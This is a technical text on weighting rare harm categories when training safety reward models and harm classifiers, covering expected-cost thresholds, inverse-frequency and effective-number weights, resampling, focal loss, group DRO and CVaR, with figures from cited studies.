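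Such small groups cause more trouble in training than in measurement. The 19 categories and three severity levels of PKU-SafeRLHF give 55 usable combinations, since Ji and colleagues define no severe level for copyright harm and no minor level for human trafficking. The 100 rare pairs in the earlier example would average fewer than two per combination. If all 55 groups and the ordinary pairs had equal total weight, one pair from a group of two would count half as much as all 99,900 ordinary pairs together, so one wrong label there could do serious damage.

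A developer can keep the detailed labels for auditing and merge groups for training. Merging makes most sense when the groups' errors are about equally serious and a reader would recognise their harms from similar signs.

### Frequency, severity and expected cost

Once the groups exist, each needs a cost. The quantity to minimise is

expected cost = Σ (prevalence × error rate × cost per error)

with the sum running over all groups. Prevalence here means prevalence in use, which can differ greatly from a group's share of the dataset. The cost per error depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely the response is to lead to it.

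Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that with two classes, the best classifier depends only on each class's prevalence multiplied by its error cost, and specifically on the ratio of the two products, so it stays the same if a harm becomes ten times rarer and ten times worse. If the training data have the same mix of groups as actual use, each pair's weight should therefore be its cost, because the number of pairs already reflects prevalence. If the mix differs, the developer should multiply the cost by the group's prevalence in use and divide by its share of the data. For a harm that makes up 5% of a safety dataset but 0.1% of use, each pair gets a weight of one-fiftieth of its cost.

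Balanced error implicitly sets different costs. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that it is an expected cost that weights each error by the inverse of its class's frequency. If a share π of responses is harmful, a miss therefore counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm, which is 12.9 times at 7.18% prevalence and 999 times at 0.1%. Adding harmless examples to the test set increases the weight of a miss, although the harm is no worse.

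Ranking two harms by frequency can even put them in the wrong order. The table shows invented figures for 100,000 cases, with one mild harm as the unit of cost. A mild harm might be a rude remark about an obscure hobby, and a catastrophic harm might be usable instructions for a mass poisoning.

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Cost per error | Expected cost | Inverse-frequency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
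| Ordinary pairs | 99,890 | 25% | 0.1 | 2,497 | 1 |
| Mild harm | 10 | 50% | 1 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophic harm | 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Inverse-frequency weighting gives a pair about the mild harm ten times the weight of a pair about the catastrophe. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 10% saves 4 units in the mild group and 400,000 in the catastrophic group, but balanced error falls by 13.3 points in both cases.

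An OpenAI experiment shows that the rate and severity of errors can move in opposite directions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to help as far as the safety policy allows. The second model gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. But across all malicious requests, its unsafe answers were less harmful, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. Judged by error rate alone, the second model did worse on the requests for help with wrongdoing, but the expected cost may well have fallen.

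### From costs to a threshold

Costs also determine when to block a response. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a harm classifier estimates that a response is harmful with probability p. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × miss cost, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. Blocking is cheaper when

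p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

The threshold for blocking a response is 50% if a miss and a false alarm count equally, and 1% if a miss counts 99 times as much. Balanced error weights them so that the threshold equals the prevalence of harmful responses. At 0.1% prevalence, the system would therefore block any response with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

This rule needs a probability, and a reward model's score cannot serve as one because only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A harm classifier does give probabilities, but they depend on the share of harmful answers in its training data. Elkan's correction multiplies the predicted odds of harm by the overall odds of harm in actual use, then divides by the overall odds in the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on data like BeaverTails, where 55.36% of answers are unsafe, and used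 where 0.1% are. A predicted probability of 90% then becomes about 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold. The correction assumes that harmful answers have the same characteristics in training and in use, and that harmless answers do too. This is doubtful when the training prompts come from people trying to provoke harm.

Very low thresholds also require more precision than current models have. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Their model had an error of 0.017 on BeaverTails and 0.076 on a test with unfamiliar safety policies, while the widely used LlamaGuard-3-8B had errors of 0.119 and 0.169. The error may be smaller near zero, but a model that is off by 1.7 percentage points on average gives little support for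 a threshold of 0.1%. Developers who want such a threshold have to check calibration at low probabilities separately, with many harmless examples.

### Who sets the costs

Developers who never discuss how serious each error is still weight the errors when they choose a metric. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, and argues that accuracy is meaningful only if they are, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-offs. Its example is the trade-off between a patient's death and erectile dysfunction, which patients weigh differently.

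OpenAI's written policies largely define the groups and the penalty for each error. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Mild violations lose part of the reward, and severe or definite ones lose all of it. The product cannot fall below zero, so instructions for a mass poisoning get the same reward as a safe but useless answer. The largest possible penalty is therefore the full reward for a helpful answer, which is low for a catastrophe given its expected harm.

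Jiang and colleagues let whoever deploys the model write the policy. For each type of harm, a language model listed subtypes and ranked them by severity, then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the rule. The researchers kept two versions as a training pair only if a statistical test confirmed that the stricter one covered nearly everything the lenient one did. Adding these pairs raised their reward model's accuracy from 58.3% to 76.2% on test pairs built the same way, and from 66.1% to 76.6% on safety preferences from Safe RLHF. This is direct evidence that a reward model can learn to rank harms by severity without anyone assigning numbers, but it doesn't show that the model learns how much worse one harm is than another.

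The deployer had only partial control. Under the full policy, the model flagged 84.3% of answers that broke one particular rule. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 points, while explicitly permitting the content lowered it by 70.8 points. Where the written policy doesn't cover something, the norms from training still largely apply. Those norms come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, which Kang and colleagues note are the source of most of the 150 or more policies behind their benchmark.

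The public could be asked to set the costs instead, but behavioural economics has found that people overweight rare catastrophes and feel losses more strongly than gains. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models this with prospect theory, which replaces a probability p with a decision weight, here exp(−(−ln p)^γ). At γ = 0.69, one of the values from the classic research, a 0.1% chance of disaster is weighted as if it were 2.2%. At γ = 0.5, the paper's value for its most risk-sensitive users, it is weighted as if it were 7.2%.

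Tung and colleagues tested what this does to a learned reward. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, ran each possible action 50 times to estimate how often it led to collisions and other outcomes, and had simulated users choose between actions. They compared two learners, both trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. One assumed that users weigh probabilities evenly, and the other estimated how users distort probabilities as well as what they value. The learner that estimated distortions chose much better actions for risk-sensitive users, by those users' own standards, but the simpler learner did better for users who weighed probabilities evenly. No real people took part, and nobody has yet repeated the test with language models.

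If the result does carry over, annotators who reject a response because of a remote danger may already be giving that danger too much weight, and weighting those pairs heavily in training would exaggerate it further. Whether to correct for this is both a moral and a statistical question, since some people would, on reflection, defend extra caution about catastrophes. Developers can at least separate the estimate of risk from the moral judgment by asking experts how likely a response is to lead to harm and asking the public how many wrongly refused requests they would accept to prevent one such harm.

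The answers will differ widely, but a decision may not depend on the exact figure. Suppose a training method cuts the catastrophic group's error rate in the table from 50% to 10% and raises the ordinary error rate from 25% to 26%. It prevents 40 catastrophic errors and adds about 1,000 ordinary ones. The method is worth using if one catastrophic error is worse than 25 ordinary ones, so people who put the ratio at 1,000 and people who put it at 1,000,000 can agree to use it. The developer should also test the decision against different estimates of prevalence. If the catastrophe is ten times rarer than the developer thought, the break-even ratio rises to 250. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds this uncertainty into the evaluation of medical classifiers, with one parameter for how much worse one type of error is than the other and a range of possible populations.

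The choice of reward model sometimes depends on how serious each error is. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy to follow the rules of a fictional Arab publisher, once with their own reward model and once with an ordinary language model as the judge of safety. The policy trained with their reward model scored higher for helpfulness (4.75 versus 3.80) but lower for safety (0.77 versus 0.92). It also had the higher combined score, which multiplies the two, but a publisher that would be sued over one bad page would probably choose the other policy.

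## Reweighting and resampling by frequency

Reweighting is simple to apply to preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset becomes

loss = Σ w × (−log σ(score gap)) / Σ w

where both sums run over all preference pairs and w is the weight of the pair's group. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average loss. Doubling all the weights changes nothing, because only their ratios matter.

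Researchers already weight preference pairs, but for reasons other than rarity. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how upweighting each pair would change a reward model's loss on RM-Bench, then retrains the model with weights chosen to remove a bias. *DynaCF* (2026) lowers the weight of pairs on which the reward model relies on superficial features, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies learned weights to preference data from mixed sources. Long-tailed learning usually sets an example's weight from n, the number of examples in its group.

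### Three weighting schemes

Inverse frequency gives each example a weight of 1/n, so that every group has the same total weight. In BeaverTails, discrimination has 24,006 labels and child abuse has 1,664, so a child-abuse label would get 14.4 times the weight of a discrimination label. (These are labels on single answers, not preference pairs.)

*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia et al., 2019) reports that weighting by inverse frequency often performs poorly on large, highly imbalanced image datasets, and that other researchers had switched to 1/√n. The square root cuts the ratio in the example from 14.4 to 3.8.

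Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe a more general method that raises the full weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 means no weighting, 0.5 is the square root, and 1 means full weighting. Full weights give estimates that are correct on average but unstable when the sample is small. Lower powers make the estimates more stable but add some bias.

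Cui and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary compromise. They assumed that a class contains only N distinct examples and that everything else nearly duplicates one of them. If the examples collected so far cover E of the N, the next one is a duplicate with probability E/N and otherwise adds 1. The expected coverage after n examples is therefore

E(n) = 1 + β × E(n − 1), with β = (N − 1)/N

and since the first example always adds 1, this works out to

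E(n) = 1 + β + β² + … + β^(n−1) = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β)

Cui and colleagues call E(n) the effective number of samples and use 1/E(n) as the weight. When β is 0, all groups get the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency.

The weights depend heavily on β. At 0.9999, which corresponds to 10,000 distinct examples per class, a child-abuse label gets 5.9 times the weight of a discrimination label. At 0.999, or 1,000 distinct examples, it gets only 1.2 times the weight, because the 1,664 child-abuse labels would cover about 811 of the 1,000 examples and the 24,006 discrimination labels would cover practically all of them.

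Cui and colleagues used the same N for every class in a dataset because they had no good way to estimate it separately. A shared N is doubtful for harms, because there are probably fewer ways to explain how to make a particular poison than to express contempt for a group of people.

The effective-number ratio also depends on whether the developer counts labels or distinct answers. If both categories have the dataset's average number of labels per answer, they contain roughly 7,170 and 500 distinct answers. Counting answers instead of labels leaves the inverse-frequency ratio at 14.4 but raises the effective-number ratio from 5.9 to 10.6 at β = 0.9999, and from 1.2 to 2.6 at β = 0.999. Developers can choose β by testing several values on held-out data.

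### What a large weight costs

Take the earlier example of 100 rare pairs among 100,000, and give each rare pair a weight of 100. The group's share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to 10,000/109,900, or 9.1%. The price is a noisier estimate of the loss, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 109,900² / 1,099,900 ≈ 11,000

If losses vary about equally in both groups, the weighted average over 100,000 pairs is as noisy as a plain average over 11,000, and its random error is about three times as large as without the weights. Cui and colleagues point out that this effective sample size differs from the effective number of samples.

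The table applies each scheme to both examples. The last three columns refer to the 100 rare pairs among 99,900 ordinary ones.

| Scheme | Weight ratio in BeaverTails | Weight ratio, rare to ordinary | Rare pairs' share of weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 1.0% | 92,000 |
| Square root | 3.8 | 31.6 | 3.1% | 53,000 |
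| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 5.9 | 100 | 9.1% | 11,000 |
| Inverse frequency | 14.4 | 999 | 50% | 400 |

Inverse-frequency weighting assigns half of the total weight to 100 pairs. If many of them come from the same few prompts or mention the same substance, the network can greatly lower its loss by learning those details. The extra weight increases the pairs' influence on training but adds no new information about the harm.

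Reweighting also amplifies wrong labels. At a weight of 100, 20 mislabeled rare pairs count as much as 2,000 mislabeled ordinary pairs.

The noise is uneven during training. Most batches of 64 contain no rare pair, but when one appears, it carries 100 of the batch's 163 units of weight (61%) and largely determines that update.

A rare pair can have less influence than its weight intends if the code divides each batch's loss by that batch's total weight. With batches of 64 pairs, a rare pair with weight 100 gets 61% of one update, while an ordinary pair with weight 1 in an ordinary batch gets 1/64. The ratio is about 39, not the intended 100. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this but makes the updates that include a rare pair larger. Many training programs cap the size of an update, which can reduce the rare pair's influence again.

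### Copying rare pairs or discarding common ones

Resampling changes how often the network trains on each group but leaves the loss unchanged. Including each rare pair 100 times gives the group the same 9.1% share, so a batch of 64 contains about six rare pairs on average. The updates are steadier than with weights, but the network trains on the same 100 pairs repeatedly and can memorise them. Cui and colleagues preferred weights to oversampling because duplicates slow training and encourage overfitting.

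Undersampling instead discards common pairs. To reach 9.1% this way, the developer would keep only 999 of the 99,900 ordinary pairs, leaving 1,099 in total. That is a tenth of the effective sample size with weights, and the reward model would lose most of its examples of accuracy, tone and everything else that people usually care about.

Weighting and copying can also be combined. Ten copies of each rare pair, each with a weight of 10, give the group the same total influence as a single copy with a weight of 100 or 100 copies with a weight of 1. The combination causes smaller jumps between batches than weighting alone and repeats each pair less often than copying alone.

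### Why the effect of weights can fade

Weights may lose their effect if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, 2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the effect had disappeared.

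Byrd and Lipton also compared how differently weighted networks labelled each test image. For each weight, they took a vote among nine runs. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on an image's label. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. When the researchers flipped 5% of the training labels, the network could still memorise the data, and the weights still ended up having little effect.

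They found the same pattern in text when they trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as matching took more than 100 epochs to settle.

In another experiment, which dealt with imbalance directly, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images in one class and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate. The network still favoured the larger class. Because the weights did not undo the effect of removing images, Byrd and Lipton suggested undersampling as a possible alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough.

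The effect of the weights fades because of the shape of the Bradley-Terry loss. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the score gaps. At a large gap z, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of about e^−z, so a pair with a weight of 100 produces about the same gradient as an unweighted pair whose gap is smaller by ln 100, or about 4.6. That difference is large when typical gaps are around 1.5 but small when they reach 50.

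Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear model approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, which affect only how fast it gets there. If none can, the weights permanently affect how the model fits the part of the data it cannot separate.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, including weights that depend on the loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameter values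 reachable this way fits all the examples exactly. Weights change the path training takes, but training always arrives at those same values if it reaches zero training error.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, again with squared error. They also proved it for linear models trained with the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. For wide networks trained with the logistic loss, their proof covers only training that includes a penalty on how far the parameters move. Their proofs assume that training continues for a very long time and that no example's weight shrinks to zero.

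Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But Zhai and colleagues showed that the penalty has to be strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. Otherwise the result is close to that of unweighted training. A developer who wants the weights to keep their effect in a long training run therefore has to accept lower accuracy on the training data.

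### Reward models trained for one epoch

Developers often train reward models for only about one epoch, so fading is probably not the main problem for them. This is an inference from experiments and proofs on classification and regression.

Byrd and Lipton found that the effects were strongest early in training and began to fade long after the network had fitted all its training data. A reward model that has seen each pair once usually still ranks many of them incorrectly. Training can also be very slow to reach the common end point. In the linear case, Xu and colleagues derived a bound on the remaining difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. The bound after a million steps is half the bound after 1,000.

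A reward model with a frozen backbone fits the theory more closely. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the score often comes from a small linear layer on top of the language model. If Bradley-Terry training updates only that layer, it is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' vectors, which is the linear case in the proofs.

But Zhai and colleagues require those differences to be linearly independent, which is impossible with 100,000 pairs and vectors of a few thousand numbers. The layer probably cannot rank every pair correctly, especially where annotators contradict each other. If it cannot, the relevant result is Xu and colleagues' for data that a linear model cannot separate, where weights keep some of their effect.

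Fading is more likely in the rare group, because a network can memorise 100 pairs long before it has fitted the other 99,900. If it trains on each rare pair many times, through copying or extra epochs, and their score gaps grow to 7, the slope of the loss falls to about 0.0009. Even with a weight of 100, each rare pair then has a strength of only 0.09, less than a third of the average of 0.3 assumed earlier for an ordinary pair.

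The training loss on the rare group would then be very low, whether or not the model had learned to recognise new cases of the harm. Developers can check by comparing the score gaps on rare training pairs with those on rare pairs held out of training. If the gaps keep growing on the training pairs but stay flat on the held-out pairs, a larger weight is unlikely to help, and the developer needs more varied pairs.

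Byrd and Lipton mostly measured how many test cases the network assigned to each class, which has no equivalent in a reward model. For a reward model, the useful measure is how many rare pairs it wasn't trained on it ranks correctly as training continues.

### Resampling in a reward model

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test in *Hummer*, changing how often a reward model saw different types of preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to sort about 46,000 pairs by the quality on which the two responses differed most: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone or specificity. They then trained a single reward model on all six groups with the Bradley-Terry loss.

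Their sampler starts by drawing equally from each group. Every 128 training steps, it measures the model's accuracy on each group and updates the group's share of the batch:

new share = old share + η × (average accuracy − group's accuracy)

The method then rescales the shares to add up to one. A group with below-average accuracy gets more of the next batches, and η determines how quickly the shares change. The method starts from balanced sampling, then adjusts the shares by accuracy rather than frequency.

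To test the adaptive sampler on imbalanced data, Wu and colleagues made tone and specificity a tenth as common as the other four groups. A reward model trained on the plain mixture did very well on accuracy and depth but poorly on the two rare groups. Sampling the groups equally throughout training achieved only 70–95% of the adaptive sampler's performance across the groups. This is direct evidence that a reward model can neglect rare groups and that the choice of sampling method matters. But the imbalance was only 10 to 1, compared with 999 to 1 in the earlier example, and none of the groups was about harm.

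Wu and colleagues tested the method's effect on harm separately, using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. The reward model scored the harmful response higher in 46.6% of pairs without the adaptive sampler and in 46.4% with it. With the sampler, the model's score on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, rose from 68.55 to 71.52.

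The sampler had no harm group to draw from, so there was little reason to expect it to reduce the model's preference for harmful responses.

### Effective-number weights in a preference loss

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined effective-number weights with preference pairs in PVminerLLM2, a language model that labels patients' messages to their doctors. The dataset had 1,137 messages, eight main labels, such as shared decision-making and care coordination, and 33 finer labels. Each example's weight depended on its rarest main label. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but it trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model, using differences in the probabilities the policy gives to the two outputs in a pair.

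Adding the weights alone raised the average F1 score of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 72.65 to 74.68. F1 rose by about two points on the main labels, three on the finer labels, and less than one on finding the right passage in the message.

Preference training alone had lowered the model's average score from 77.9, and the class weights recovered less than half of the drop. A different addition, which keeps the probability of correct outputs from falling, raised the score to 78.79 without class weights. Combining this addition with class weights and extra weight on the most important words raised the score to 80.80.

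The results for individual labels do not follow frequency closely either. Compared with the model before preference training, the full system raised F1 from 11.1 to 38.7 on a label with 61 examples, but lowered it from 50.0 to 33.3 on one with 37. These changes reflect the whole system, so they do not isolate the effect of the weights. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to how they built the preference pairs, which taught the model to separate similar labels too sharply.

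They also suggest that the weights helped less because one message can have several labels. The same problem would arise with overlapping harms, because giving extra weight to a response that combines a rare harm with a common one also gives extra weight to the common harm.

### Balanced training of a harm classifier

Harm classifiers provide evidence about harm itself. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained one to recognise unsafe prompts in the Mandarin used in Taiwan. Their main version used 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, similar to the share in real conversations with AI. They trained another version on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts. Both sets contained about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the balanced set left out more than nine-tenths of the safe ones, so the comparison tested undersampling.

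A third version was also balanced but left out unsafe prompts that a language model had written. Chu and colleagues tested all three on 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe, which makes 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts. The counts in the last two columns follow from these totals and the published rates.

| Training set | Prompts | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
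| Natural mix | 16,267 | 0.940 | 0.002 | 8 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.009 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, no model-written prompts | 1,078 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 3 | 9 |

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier caught. Balancing appears to increase both recall and false alarms, but the first two versions differ by only three misses and four false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from nearly 0% to about 1.0% for the natural mix and from about 0.3% to 2.2% for the balanced set. The balanced set was also one-seventh the size, so the extra false alarms could come from having fewer safe training examples rather than from the balance itself.

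If the differences are real, the value of balancing depends on how common unsafe prompts are. When 7.18% of prompts are unsafe, the balanced version has the lower expected loss if a miss is more than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm. When only 0.1% are unsafe, a miss would have to be more than about 330 times as bad.

The balanced classifier was not clearly better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Chu and colleagues also compared the versions across all thresholds, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The version trained on the natural mix scored 0.970, and the one trained on the balanced set scored 0.950. Balancing may mostly have made the classifier more likely to call a prompt unsafe, which a developer could also achieve by lowering the threshold of the version trained on the natural mix.

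A reward model compares responses without using a threshold, so this kind of gain could carry over only to a cost model used to block responses. With a cost model, too, the developer can keep all the safe examples and choose the threshold after training.

### A weight chosen for recall

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a much larger weight. They built classifiers to remove harmful text from pretraining data, and rated each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Since most web text is safe, they multiplied the loss on every example rated above 0 by a constant, 100 for their larger classifiers. They trained those classifiers for five epochs, after one epoch of training only the final layer.

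Maini and colleagues describe the constant as a trade-off between recall and the overall F1 score. They chose values that favoured recall because they cared more about removing unsafe text than about keeping every harmless page.

A weight of 100 was far higher than inverse class frequency would have given. The training mixture had about 30,000 web texts, most of them safe, and 9,000 texts from collections of toxic material, so inverse frequency would have weighted unsafe examples roughly three times as heavily as safe ones. The rest of the weight reflected the researchers' judgment that missing an unsafe text was worse than flagging a safe one. That judgment suited a filter, where a false alarm discards one web page out of billions, but in a reward model the same caution could teach an assistant to refuse harmless requests.

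## Weighting by loss: robust and risk-sensitive training

A fixed weight still applies after the model has learned the group it was meant to help. Several methods instead set the weights from the model's current errors. The adaptive sampler in *Hummer* used each group's accuracy. Most other methods use the loss, which training software calculates for every pair anyway.

As with JTT, the method that concentrates on high-loss examples, the pairs singled out can be missed harms, wrong labels or cases on which reasonable people disagree. An invented dataset of 100,000 pairs shows how much this matters:

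| Group | Pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,400 | 0.40 |
| Moderate harm | 500 | 0.70 |
| Severe harm | 100 | 1.70 |

Suppose 9,900 of the ordinary pairs have doubtful labels and a loss of 2.0 each, while the other 89,500 have a loss of about 0.22 each. Every pair in the two harm groups has its group's average loss. The average loss over the whole dataset is 0.403, of which the severe group contributes only 0.0017.

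### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 for object detectors, which examine thousands of regions in each photograph, nearly all of them empty background. It shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right. For a preference pair, let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

When γ is 0, the focal loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss. When γ is 2, a common choice, a pair keeps 4% of its loss if the reward model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the labeled preference, and 67% if it assigns 0.18.

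In the example, the focal loss raises the severe group's share of the total weight from 0.1% to 0.6%. It raises the doubtful pairs' share far more, from 9.9% to 66%, because it treats each pair separately and cannot distinguish a missed harm from a bad label.

The focal loss also changes the scores on ordinary pairs. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the score gap that minimizes the loss falls from 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry loss to about 0.52 under the focal loss with γ = 2. The ranking stays correct, but reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap, so a developer would have to readjust the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

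### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, compares average losses between groups and trains the model to make the largest of them as small as possible:

minimise over models: the maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues published the standard training procedure in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
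2. Draw a batch with pairs from each group and calculate each group's average loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Update the network on the weighted sum of the group losses, then return to step 2.

With η at 0.5, far larger than a developer would use, the first update in the example multiplies the three weights by 1.22, 1.42 and 2.34. After rescaling, ordinary pairs have 24.5% of the weight, moderate harms 28.5% and severe harms 47.0%. A second update with the same losses would raise severe harms to 61%. Once training brings the loss on severe harms below that of the other groups, their weight starts to shrink.

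These weights apply to whole groups. After the first update, a single severe pair counts about 1,900 times as much as an ordinary one. Group DRO therefore has all the problems that inverse-frequency weighting has with small groups, and it can weight them even more heavily. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO improves large networks' performance on new examples from the worst group only with strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the networks fit the training data. This is consistent with the proof by Zhai and colleagues. Without such limits, the network memorises every group, and the training losses no longer indicate which group needs more weight.

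Tests on language models have given modest results. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They sorted text about emotions into six groups by similarity and changed the mix of groups at test time. Group weights alone raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.2% to 76.8% in one small model and left it at 83.4% in another. Their full method, which also allows for altered prompts and uncertain labels, did better, but none of the main tests concerned harm.

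Standard group DRO can also hurt performance. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. In the three smaller Llama models they tested, group DRO lowered the average F1 score by 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on the finer ones, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the drop to noisy loss estimates when batches contain few examples of some groups, and to group DRO taking weight away from easier groups. Their version tracks a moving average of each group's loss, raises the weight only of groups that stay difficult, and caps the increase. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1.1 points on average.

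### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. For a reward model, CVaR at 10% is the average loss over the 10% of pairs with the highest losses. When a model is trained to minimize it, the other pairs have no effect on the model until their losses rise into that range.

A developer doesn't have to sort the whole dataset to find those pairs. If a is the fraction to keep, CVaR equals

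the minimum over t of: t + (1/a) × average of max(loss − t, 0)

The best t is the loss at the border between the worst fraction and the rest, and training can adjust it along with the network. In the example, the worst 10% consists of the 9,900 doubtful pairs and the 100 severe ones. The border is at a loss of 1.7, so CVaR is 1.7 + 10 × 0.0297 = 1.997.

CVaR at level a can raise a pair's weight by at most a factor of 1/a, so at 10% it can raise the severe group's share from 0.1% to at most 1%. It does so here, but the other 99% of the weight goes to doubtful pairs. CVaR can also rank groups by average loss instead of ranking individual pairs. It then takes groups, starting with the highest average loss, until they make up 10% of the data. Here that includes all the severe and moderate pairs and a representative sample of the ordinary ones.

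The table compares where each method puts its weight.

| Method | Other ordinary pairs | Doubtful ordinary pairs | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 32.0% | 66.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| CVaR at 10%, by pair | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| CVaR at 10%, by group | 84.6% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Group DRO, one update | 22.1% | 2.4% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

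Averaging the loss over a group protects against doubtful labels only when they are spread through a large group. If most of the 100 severe pairs have wrong labels, group DRO will concentrate on those pairs.

### Robust training of a reward model

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) tested loss-based weights directly on reward models. Without dividing the pairs into groups, the method looks for the mix of pairs with the highest loss under the current model, among all mixes within a distance ρ of the training data. It then trains on that mix, which is the same as plain training when ρ = 0.

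In practice, the software reweights the pairs within each small batch. The experiments mainly used total variation as the distance measure. Under this measure, the worst mix moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest. Each processor handled batches of 16 pairs, so every pair starts with 6.25% of the weight. At ρ = 0.2, the pair with the highest loss ends up with 26.25%, the three with the lowest losses get nothing, and the fourth-lowest drops to 5%.

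A pair's weight can therefore rise to at most 4.2 times its normal value. Even if every rare pair had the highest loss in its batch, a group that makes up 0.1% of the data would supply only 0.42% of the weight. Usually, another pair in the batch would have a higher loss, so the group's share would be smaller.

Mandal and colleagues trained their models for two epochs on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and tested them on RewardBench. One model was based on Gemma, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test pairs it ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

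| ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best setting, 0.2, did not improve safety. Nearly all the improvement was in reasoning. When Mandal and colleagues broke down a single run, most of the reasoning gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. They don't know why reasoning benefits. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell by 2.5 points, and the overall gain of 0.6 points is about as large as its standard error. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same setting lowered the average from 79.3% to 78.8% and left safety almost unchanged.

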